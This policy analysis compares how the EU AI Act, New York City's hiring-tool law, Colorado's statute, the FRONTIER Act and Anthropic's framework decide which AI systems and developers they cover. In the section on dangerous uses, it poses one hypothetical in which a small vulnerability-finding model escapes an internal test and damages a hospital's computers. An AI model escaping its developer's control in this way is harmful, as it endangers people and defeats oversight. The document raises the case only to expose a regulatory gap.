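A system loses the exemption if it profiles people. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The scoring program with 50 numbers profiles applicants, so if it counts as an AI system, it is high-risk even when the recruiter treats its score as one hint among many. A tool that groups applicants by the languages they say they speak is harder to classify, because it sorts people by their personal data but arguably doesn't evaluate them.

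The profiling exception is probably the best-designed part of the category because it depends on what the system does with people's data, which an inspector can find out from the system itself. A score's influence on a decision is harder to check because it depends on the habits of whoever reads the score.

A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons before it sells the system, show them to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register, which the European Parliament and Council consider crucial for public accountability. A provider that decides its product isn't on the list at all, or isn't AI, has none of these duties, so it doesn't have to record its reasons.

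The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines for these decisions, with a comprehensive list of practical examples, by 2 February 2026. It missed the deadline and published a draft in May. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) describes the examples in the draft as non-exhaustive.

### How many systems are hard to classify

Before the Act was final, the German organisation appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in business, tested how clear the categories were. For appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), its staff classified 106 systems that companies use in their ordinary operations. They found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study discusses unclear cases under critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, so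 even hiring systems, one of the most familiar uses on the list, were sometimes hard to classify.

The 40% figure calls for some caution. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) took its systems from a library of business uses that appliedAI had compiled in a project with Germany's economics ministry, so they aren't a random sample. Most are industrial, and the sample leans towards Germany and the EU. The institute also acknowledges that some cases were unclear because it knew too little about the system, rather than because of the law. Most importantly, its staff worked from the drafts under negotiation in 2023 and did not apply the exemption in Article 6(3). That exemption would have moved some systems out of the high-risk class, but it might also have created new disputes about what counts as a preparatory task.

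A newer study found less uncertainty. For the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, researchers used legal experts, a language model and manual checks to classify 628 German start-ups. They could not reach a conclusion about 69 of them, or 11%. Of the other 559, they rated 142 high-risk, or 25.4%. If all the undecided start-ups turned out to be high-risk, the share would be

(142 + 69) / 628 ≈ 34%

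The Act's final wording may be clearer than the drafts, but the two samples are too different to prove it. The second study also classified each start-up's highest-risk use, so it measures how many companies have at least one high-risk product. The share of all their products that are high-risk would be lower.

Neither study measured over-inclusion, because nobody checked whether the systems rated high-risk were likely to hurt anyone. The use-based category does cover many more start-ups than a frontier definition would. About a quarter of the start-ups that could be classified have a high-risk product, while few if any are likely to have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP.

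### When a simple formula counts as AI

The high-risk list applies only to AI systems, which the Act defines partly by their ability to infer, from the input they receive, how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Separate Commission guidelines on this definition, issued in February 2025, exclude several kinds of simple software. One is basic data processing, such as sorting or filtering a spreadsheet. Another is a predictor that a basic statistical rule could match, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The guidelines also exclude traditional chess programs that evaluate positions with rules their programmers wrote and learn nothing from data.

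The 50-number scoring program is a harder case. A programmer would probably build it with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted facts about a person and converts the total into a probability. In a passage about mathematical optimisation, the guidelines mention linear and logistic regression among the established methods outside the definition. But lenders have used logistic regression for decades to judge creditworthiness, a use on the high-risk list. If the exclusion covered every use of the method, a lender could escape the rules by choosing an older technique, even though a borrower it wrongly refused would be no better off.

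The exclusion makes more sense if it is read more narrowly, as covering regression used to aid calculation but not regression used to judge people. The guidelines don't say this clearly, though, and they don't bind courts. So even a law that ignores size can miss a very small system if its definition of AI requires a certain degree of sophistication.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them in amendments that came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council say they postponed the rules because technical standards and guidance were late and governments had been slow to set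 up national authorities.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the new rules apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A CV-sorting product that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

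The amendments also narrowed the definition of "safety component", because legislators concluded that the original risked covering more systems than the danger justified. AI in a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a safety component. Under the new text, software that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety doesn't count unless its failure would endanger someone. Software that saves electricity in a lift would therefore normally be exempt, but not if a fault could make the lift drop.

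Nobody can yet say how well the European categories work in practice, because companies have not had to comply with them. New York City has had a use-based rule since 2023.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated employment decision tools, which are software that screens people for jobs or promotions. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

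The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. For each group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

The city's rules, reproduced with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), give the example of a tool that selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), for an impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 if the employer publishes the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

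The law covers a broad range of technology, including statistical modelling and data analytics as well as AI. The city's rules require only that a computer at least partly chose the inputs or their weights to make the predictions more accurate. The 50-number program would clearly meet this test, but whether it meets the EU's definition is debatable. The law explicitly excludes some tools, including spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets.

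New York City's law is much narrower about use, covering a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city counts a tool as doing this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

The second of these can exclude employers that rely heavily on a tool while covering others that rely on it much less. An employer that bases its decision half on a tool's score and half on an interview is outside the law, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. An employer that gives the same score a weight of 30%, and ten other factors 7% each, is covered.

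An employer can therefore leave the law's scope without changing its software, by giving the interview slightly more weight on paper or telling recruiters that the score is only advisory. Outsiders cannot easily check how much attention recruiters pay to the interview notes once they have seen the score.

The rules also define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. The law therefore doesn't seem to cover a tool that searches online profiles and selects people to invite to apply, even though those it passes over may never learn that the job existed.

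### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an attempt to measure compliance a few months after enforcement began. 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites and their pages on two job sites for bias audits and notices telling applicants about a hiring tool. They covered 391 employers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and then wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

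| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, although surveys suggest that AI in recruitment is widespread. The researchers could not tell which of the other 373 employers the law applied to, so they do not conclude that those employers were breaking it. Some may have used no such tool, and some may have hidden their audits too well for a student to find. Others may have decided that their tool didn't substantially assist the people making hiring decisions. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

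Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This suggests that employers commonly decided they were outside it, though the group wasn't representative and some of them may have been right. One of the other three had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers abandoning such tools because of the law. That might protect applicants from a biased program, but it might also return them to a biased recruiter whom nobody audits.

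Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool. This was sensible if the employer wanted to look responsible without admitting any duty, but it shows how much room the definition leaves for dispute over which tools are covered.

The study mostly covered employers that hire Cornell graduates, so its findings may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. These limits could have hidden some compliance, but probably not enough to change the overall finding.

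The published audits may also be a biased selection. Of 386 impact ratios in them, only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level for some group, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A bad result can help someone sue the employer, while the fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day. An employer with a bad result therefore has a strong reason to reconsider whether the law covers its tool.

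### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that judged the city's enforcement up to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. In one case, staff told the caller to complain to the employer.

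The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, in areas such as audit quality and auditor independence.

This comparison leaves out companies that had judged themselves outside the law. All 32 companies in it had published an audit, so they had already acted as if the law applied to them. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the companies came from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department therefore spent its limited effort on the companies least likely to be avoiding the law.

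Relying on complaints makes this worse, because an applicant can hardly complain about a missing notice if the notice was the only way to learn that a tool existed. *Null Compliance* attributes this problem partly to the law and describes the department as having no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller, however, concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the city rarely uses it.

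The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells these audits and gains from stricter enforcement, report that the city agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will train staff, track complaints and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it refused to look for violations that nobody has complained about, or to research why it receives so few complaints. The reforms are therefore unlikely to catch employers that have quietly classified themselves as exempt.

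The European rule should do better here, at least on paper, because a provider that claims the exemption in Article 6(3) leaves a record.

| | EU AI Act, Annex III | New York City, Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | The provider of the system | The employer or employment agency using it |
| When a hiring tool is exempt | It does only a minor or preparatory task and doesn't profile people | Its output neither outweighs every other factor nor overrules other conclusions |
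| Record that an exempt company must keep | Written assessment and an entry in the EU database | None |
| Duties apply | From 2 December 2027 | Since 5 July 2023 |

Because the duties fall on the provider, a tool also normally has one legal status throughout the EU. In New York, two employers can buy the same tool, and the law may protect applicants at one but not the other.

### Colorado starts again

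Colorado passed a broader statute than New York City's in 2024. It covered high-risk AI systems in several fields and required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the 30 June start date (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

Colorado's new statute drops the term "high-risk". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, and mainly requires documentation, disclosure and certain rights for the people affected. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the statute also removes the duty to prevent discrimination. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays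 it.

Lawyers differ on how much narrower Colorado's statute is. DLA Piper and Davis Wright Tremaine stress the reduction in scope, while Morrison Foerster thinks the statute still applies broadly to AI in consequential decisions. Much will depend on the words "materially influence", which raise the same difficulty as New York City's test. If companies can decide that a score influenced a decision only slightly, and need not tell anyone, Colorado's regulators may know as little about compliance as New York City's do.

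### Dangerous uses that no list includes

These laws would not be useful against catastrophic misuse even if they were better enforced. The EU's high-risk list, Annex III, doesn't cover a protein-design tool such as ESM3, because designing proteins is not one of the listed uses. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses, but only within the eight existing fields, none of which is biological research. Legislators would have to add a field to cover such tools.

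Even then, the rule would start from the provider's intended purpose. Someone who redirected a drug-design tool to design toxic molecules, as researchers did with MegaSyn, would not tell a regulator about the new purpose. A rule for all drug-design software would cover the tool, but it would also cover every harmless drug-design product.

The list has a similar gap for critical infrastructure. It covers AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply, because a fault could cut off power to a city, but not a program that attackers could use to break into the same network. Most of the duties would also do little against such a program. Checking its training data for bias and having a person oversee it would not help if that person were the attacker.

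The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It therefore covers an open-source program that ranks job applicants, but might not cover one that designs toxins.

A use-based rule can also look beyond the provider's stated purpose. From 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendments ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers any system for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The ban applies regardless of the model's size, and a provider can't avoid it by describing its product as a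 photo editor.

Legislators could write a similar rule for biological or chemical tools. It would be harder to apply because it takes a specialist with a laboratory to establish that a molecule is dangerous, whereas anyone can see that an image is abusive. Legislators would also have to name the misuse in advance.

A separate problem is that both laws mostly don't cover systems still in development. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, apart from testing in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) gives the wording, which the final amendments did not change. Local Law 144 likewise imposes no duties until an employer wants to use a tool. This is reasonable for hiring software, which can't reject anyone while still in development. But suppose a company trains a small model to find software flaws,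 and during an internal test the model gets out and damages a hospital's computers. The high-risk rules would probably not apply, even if the company had planned to sell the model for a listed use. California's duty to report critical safety incidents covers unreleased models, but not one this small.

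## Coverage by developer size: the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal

Use-based rules mostly miss systems that are still in development. A law could reach these systems by placing its duties on the company, whose work includes models it never sells. Two American proposals from 2026 base coverage partly on the developer's size. Both also use a compute threshold, so they miss most small models.

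### The three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. They drew it from a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls that draft the best federal framework proposed so far for frontier AI, but argues that Congress should not pass it as written. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Its safety duties applied to frontier companies, so it could have stopped a state from regulating the development of protein-design models without setting any federal rule for them.

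The FRONTIER Act covers every developer of a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties according to the developer's size. To determine size, the US House of Representatives' text counts the revenue and spending of the developer and its affiliated companies over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
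|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register; report risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

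A large developer's outside auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. A very large developer's outside assessor also judges whether the framework is good enough. Under the bill, that means a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

A developer in the lowest tier has to publish little about the dangers of its models. Its report on a new model must include any assessments of catastrophic risk made under its safety framework, but only large developers need a framework. The bill is also stricter than New York's law in letting the Attorney General seek up to $1 million a day from a frontier developer of any size. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if its developer had no sales. This power wouldn't cover a protein-design tool,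 because it isn't a frontier model.

The spending test counts money spent on any kind of AI, including narrow systems. Suppose a carmaker with huge sales spends $12 billion over three years on driving software and $100 million on one chatbot trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would be in the highest tier, alongside the leading AI companies, although its duties would concern only the chatbot and would end if it dropped the chatbot.

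Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says it focuses on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That is probably accurate for the top tier, but the lowest tier will grow as more models pass 10^26.

Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill. The US House of Representatives referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by 17 September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor. In the Senate, a bipartisan group was close to introducing its own bill in September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Senators were still negotiating in mid-October.

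### Thresholds that can only rise

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary would have to set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, but could only raise the thresholds. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this power as "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk", but raising a threshold can only reduce the number of developers the law covers.

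The official can correct the threshold by regulation when it covers too many models, but not when it covers too few. If the 10^26 threshold came to cover dozens of harmless chatbots, the official could raise it to 10^27, taking effect 180 days after publication. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations turned out to give real help with a weapon, Congress would have to amend the Act to cover it.

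The bill directs the official to consider both better hardware and better algorithms. Better hardware makes computation cheaper, which brings more companies above a fixed threshold and is a reason to raise it. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. At the rate of improvement that Gundlach and colleagues use, an ability that takes 10^26 operations when the Act passes would take about an eighth as many two years later, around the time of the first review. The official could respond only by declining to raise the threshold.

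A reasonable case for the restriction is that elected legislators would decide when new developers take on duties, and companies could plan knowing that an agency can't extend its own reach. That protection matters to a start-up that trains models just below the threshold. But Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI, so it may be slow to amend one, and until it did, the law could miss developers that endanger the public.

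It is also unclear whether an official could reverse an increase that went too far. Repealing the increase would restore the figure Congress chose but would also lower the threshold then in force.

The bill's limits on state law make such a mistake more serious. States could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws imposing such duties. If the official raised the threshold to 10^27 operations, the federal rules would no longer cover a model trained with 3 × 10^26, and states might be unable to cover it with their own. A state law on small biological models would be more likely to survive, since the bill does not count those models as frontier AI, but a court would have to decide.

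### What "and" and "or" change

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposes covering developers that build models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers require a developer to meet both a revenue test and a spending test, whereas Anthropic's proposal requires only one of the two.

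Consider a laboratory that has trained a foundation model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It earns $20 million a year and has spent $2 billion a year on AI for three years. If it has been selling its product for all of that time, its totals under the FRONTIER Act are

revenue: 3 × $20 million = $60 million

spending: 3 × $2 billion = $6 billion

The laboratory meets both tests for a large developer. But if it began selling only in the last year, its total revenue is $20 million and it stays in the lowest tier, despite having spent the same $6 billion. At $20 million a year, it would take two and a half years of sales to reach $50 million, and by then it would have spent another $5 billion.

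The table compares this laboratory with two other invented companies, assuming that all three have trained similar models and that their figures have been steady for three years unless otherwise stated.

| Company | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: $20 million a year in revenue, $2 billion a year in spending | Large | Covered | Basic duties only |
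| The same laboratory in its first year of sales | Basic duties only | Covered | Basic duties only |
| Growing AI company: $400 million a year in revenue, $900 million a year in spending | Large | Not covered | Basic duties only |
| Retailer: $10 billion a year in sales, none from AI, $200 million a year in AI spending | Basic duties only | Not covered | Large |

California's law sorts developers by revenue alone, so it puts the laboratory in the lighter class and the retailer in the heavier one, which is probably the wrong way round. Anthropic's proposal handles the laboratory best because it applies the heavier duties to developers with either high spending or high revenue. The FRONTIER Act requires both, which protects the retailer from the heavier duties but also lets a laboratory postpone them by delaying sales.

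Anthropic's proposal misses the growing AI company. The company's model used 30 times the compute threshold, but the company falls just short of both size tests, so it would have no duties. The FRONTIER Act would put it in the middle tier. Anthropic's proposal can therefore cover less than the Act, even though its compute threshold is ten times lower.

Anthropic's scope provision also doesn't require a model to be general. Read literally, it would cover a carmaker that spent over $1 billion a year on AI and trained a driving model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The carmaker would have to publish a risk report every six months, engage an outside evaluator, and test whether the model could help with biological weapons, even though a driving model can't teach biology. However, Anthropic introduces the provision as applying to models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, so legislators could add a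 condition that excludes the carmaker.

Anthropic's proposal also covers some small models. A covered developer's risk report should discuss every model the developer offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. If a leading laboratory also offered a small protein-design model, the report would have to take that model into account. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models.

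Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may eventually need less compute and that a capability threshold may then make sense. It wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year and doesn't say that they can only be raised.

### Sacks's objection

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. The next day David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He said that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he said that 10^25 FLOP was about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed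 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Sacks is right about the compute threshold on its own. If Heim and Koessler's estimates hold, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $3.5 million now and will cost less than $2 million by 2028. Many start-ups could afford that, and forecasters expect well over a hundred models to exceed that threshold by 2028.

The objection is much weaker if the bill also contains the framework's size conditions. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under those conditions, a start-up with $100 million in AI revenue and $200 million in research spending would have no duties, however much compute it used. A start-up that tripled its AI revenue every year from $20 million would pass $500 million in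 the third year. The framework would then cover it if it trained a large enough model, but few people would still call it small.

The draft doesn't match the framework exactly, though. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft a translation of the framework into legislative language but said it left out some things the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Sacks's prediction would be plausible if legislators dropped the size conditions and kept the 10^25 figure.

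The objection is stronger for established software companies, because more of their sales might count as "AI-derived revenue" as they add AI to ordinary products. The framework also doesn't specify whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's large model has itself developed a model "requiring" 10^25 FLOP. If it has, a payroll-software company with $600 million in sales could be covered after a week of fine-tuning. Legislators could prevent this by defining both terms, without raising the compute threshold.

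The size conditions are also a reason to keep the compute threshold fairly low. When compute is the only test, legislators have to set the threshold high to exempt small companies. Because the size conditions already exempt them, the threshold can be low enough to cover a model like GPT-5, which the states' threshold misses.

Anthropic's published replies have mostly answered critics who thought the draft too weak, not Sacks's complaint that it covers too much. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to suspend a model, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first. The draft would also bar every other federal agency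 from suspending a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it admitted was not precise enough.

The draft also covers fewer dangers than the FRONTIER Act. It would let a judge suspend a model only over a risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, while the Act's definition of catastrophic risk also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A judge therefore could not suspend a large general model for giving serious help with a chemical weapon, even if the model met every size condition in the draft.

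In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company was seeking rules that would hold back its rivals. Amodei meant the plan for frontier laboratories, but its duties are so heavy that covering a company by mistake would do far more damage than making it publish a report. The wording of the size conditions would therefore matter even more than in the October draft.

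### Regulating companies instead of models

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal both use the developer's size to narrow rules about models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes making the company, rather than the model, the main trigger for regulation. Its sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Regulators could then examine all of a covered company's risky activities, whichever model they involve.

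Part of the argument is that training compute is getting harder to define. Developers once used about 1% of it after the main training run, but by 2025 observers put the share at 10 to 20%. Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones, restart failed runs from a saved copy, and may soon let models keep learning after release. A law based on compute has to specify which of these operations count. Two states with the same threshold could count different operations and so treat the same model differently. A law based on spending avoids most of these questions, and accountants can measure spending more reliably than legislators can describe training methods.

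Coverage based on the company is also more stable than coverage based on individual models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, did better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. A spending test would have covered OpenAI throughout. It would also cover a company that spent billions on research and then trained an efficient model for a few million dollars.

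Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than like pharmaceuticals. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight by managing it badly. Similarly, an AI developer might fail to notice a saboteur on its staff or let a rival government steal a training method, and neither danger is a property of a particular model.

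Their most useful example for small systems is a company that has a powerful agent without hazardous biological knowledge and a much weaker model with it. A law that covers only the agent might never require anyone to consider what the two could do together, but a regulator overseeing the whole company could ask about it.

A capability trigger might work badly. If discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. A spending trigger doesn't create this incentive, because a company that spends enough is covered whatever it finds.

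Companies could try to avoid coverage by splitting their spending among several legal entities. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and the FRONTIER Act does so by adding affiliates' figures together. Only five to ten American companies are at the frontier, so such splitting would be easy to spot.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could combine company and model triggers, and call this a sensible intermediate step. But a law that also requires companies to meet a compute condition would still miss some of those they want to cover. For example, a company could spend $3 billion a year and build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If it had trained nothing larger, their sample law would cover it, but the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework would not.

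### The small firm with a dangerous tool

Suppose instead that a firm with 15 employees spends $5 million a year on a model that designs toxic molecules unusually well. The sample law would not cover the firm unless it spent 200 times as much. Lowering the spending threshold to $5 million would bring in thousands of ordinary software companies but still miss this firm. The sample law counts only research aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, so even a company-based law depends on a judgement about generality.

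For the same reason, the sample law would not cover a drug company that spent $2 billion a year on narrow chemistry models. If a leading AI laboratory built a model identical to one of the company's, regulators could ask about it as part of the laboratory's activities. The two models would be equally dangerous, but the law would treat them differently because of what else their developers did.

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim to solve this problem. They set aside narrow systems, such as tools for processing insurance claims, and focus on the most advanced developers. They concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and write that "we do not have any very good answer" to the risks from such models. Strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation.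 They are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure, which would help no matter which model an attacker used.

In their view, the largest developers would still need special rules in such a world, because those companies will have the most capable systems and may encounter new dangers first. That is a good reason to regulate large companies, but the small firm would still not be covered.

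They suggest that legislators could write a separate company-based law for one kind of danger, such as biological weapons, if only a manageable number of firms built the relevant systems. Biology doesn't seem to meet that condition. There are over a thousand known tools, most of them built by universities, and a test of revenue or AI spending would rarely cover those universities. The idea might work better for automated hacking tools, if most of the capable ones come from a few security companies that regulators can identify from their sales.

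## Proposals that combine several tests

Most recent proposals combine several tests because any one test alone misses something. For example, a 15-person firm with a dangerous chemistry model falls outside any sensible test of compute, size or use, and a capability trigger covers it only if somebody evaluates the model. Which models a combined proposal covers depends on whether a model has to meet all the tests or only one.

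Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A compute threshold covers 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones. A capability test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. If the two tests err independently, the results are:

| Rule | Dangerous models covered (of 10) | Harmless models covered (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | 8 | 198 |
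| Capability test alone | 9 | 99 |
| Must meet both | About 7 | About 20 |
| Must meet either | Nearly 10 | About 277 |

A law that covers only models meeting both tests exempts most developers of harmless models but misses more of the dangerous ones. Covering models that meet either test misses almost no dangerous models, but it brings in many more harmless ones and requires someone to test the 794 models below the compute threshold.

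South Korea's AI Basic Act applies its safety duties for high-performance models only if a model meets all of several criteria, including 10^26 operations of training compute and state-of-the-art technology, as ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* expects very few models to reach the compute figure, and the other criteria can only reduce the number of models covered.

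A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, also requires a developer to meet two tests. According to CSIS, the developer must have spent over $5 million on computation for the model and over $100 million on all its models in the past 12 months. The $5 million threshold seems intended to cover efficient models like DeepSeek's. It may already be too high, because at the price DeepSeek reported for V3, the training compute for V4-Flash would have cost about $4.2 million.

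### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose using the tests in sequence. A compute threshold identifies models that deserve a closer look, and capability tests then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They consider compute a crude sign of risk, so crossing the threshold would bring only light duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. More burdensome duties would depend on the test results. A developer might also have to protect a model against theft as a precaution, but could stop if the tests showed this was unnecessary.

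American environmental regulators already work this way. They check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and do a full risk assessment only if it does.

This design greatly reduces the harm from over-inclusion, because a harmless chatbot above the threshold would need some tests but not a permanent safety programme. It does not help with models below the threshold, which never reach the second stage. Heim and Koessler accept this and think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all.

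### Choosing a test to fit the purpose

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a working group. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), bases the choice of threshold on the purpose of the rule. It sorts thresholds by what they measure: the developer, the cost of building the model (including compute), the model's properties, or its impact on the public. Under this approach, a legislature should use headcount or revenue to protect start-ups and the results of tests for the relevant ability to prevent misuse.

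They then consider practical limits, especially how early a developer can find out that the law covers it. For example, a developer learns how many users a model has only after release, so a law can't use that number to decide who must take care in choosing training data.

Impact is the main addition to the tests discussed so far. It works well for harms that grow with use, such as a popular chatbot giving bad medical advice, but much less well for weapons, because a toxin-design tool with one user could be more dangerous than a translation app with 50 million.

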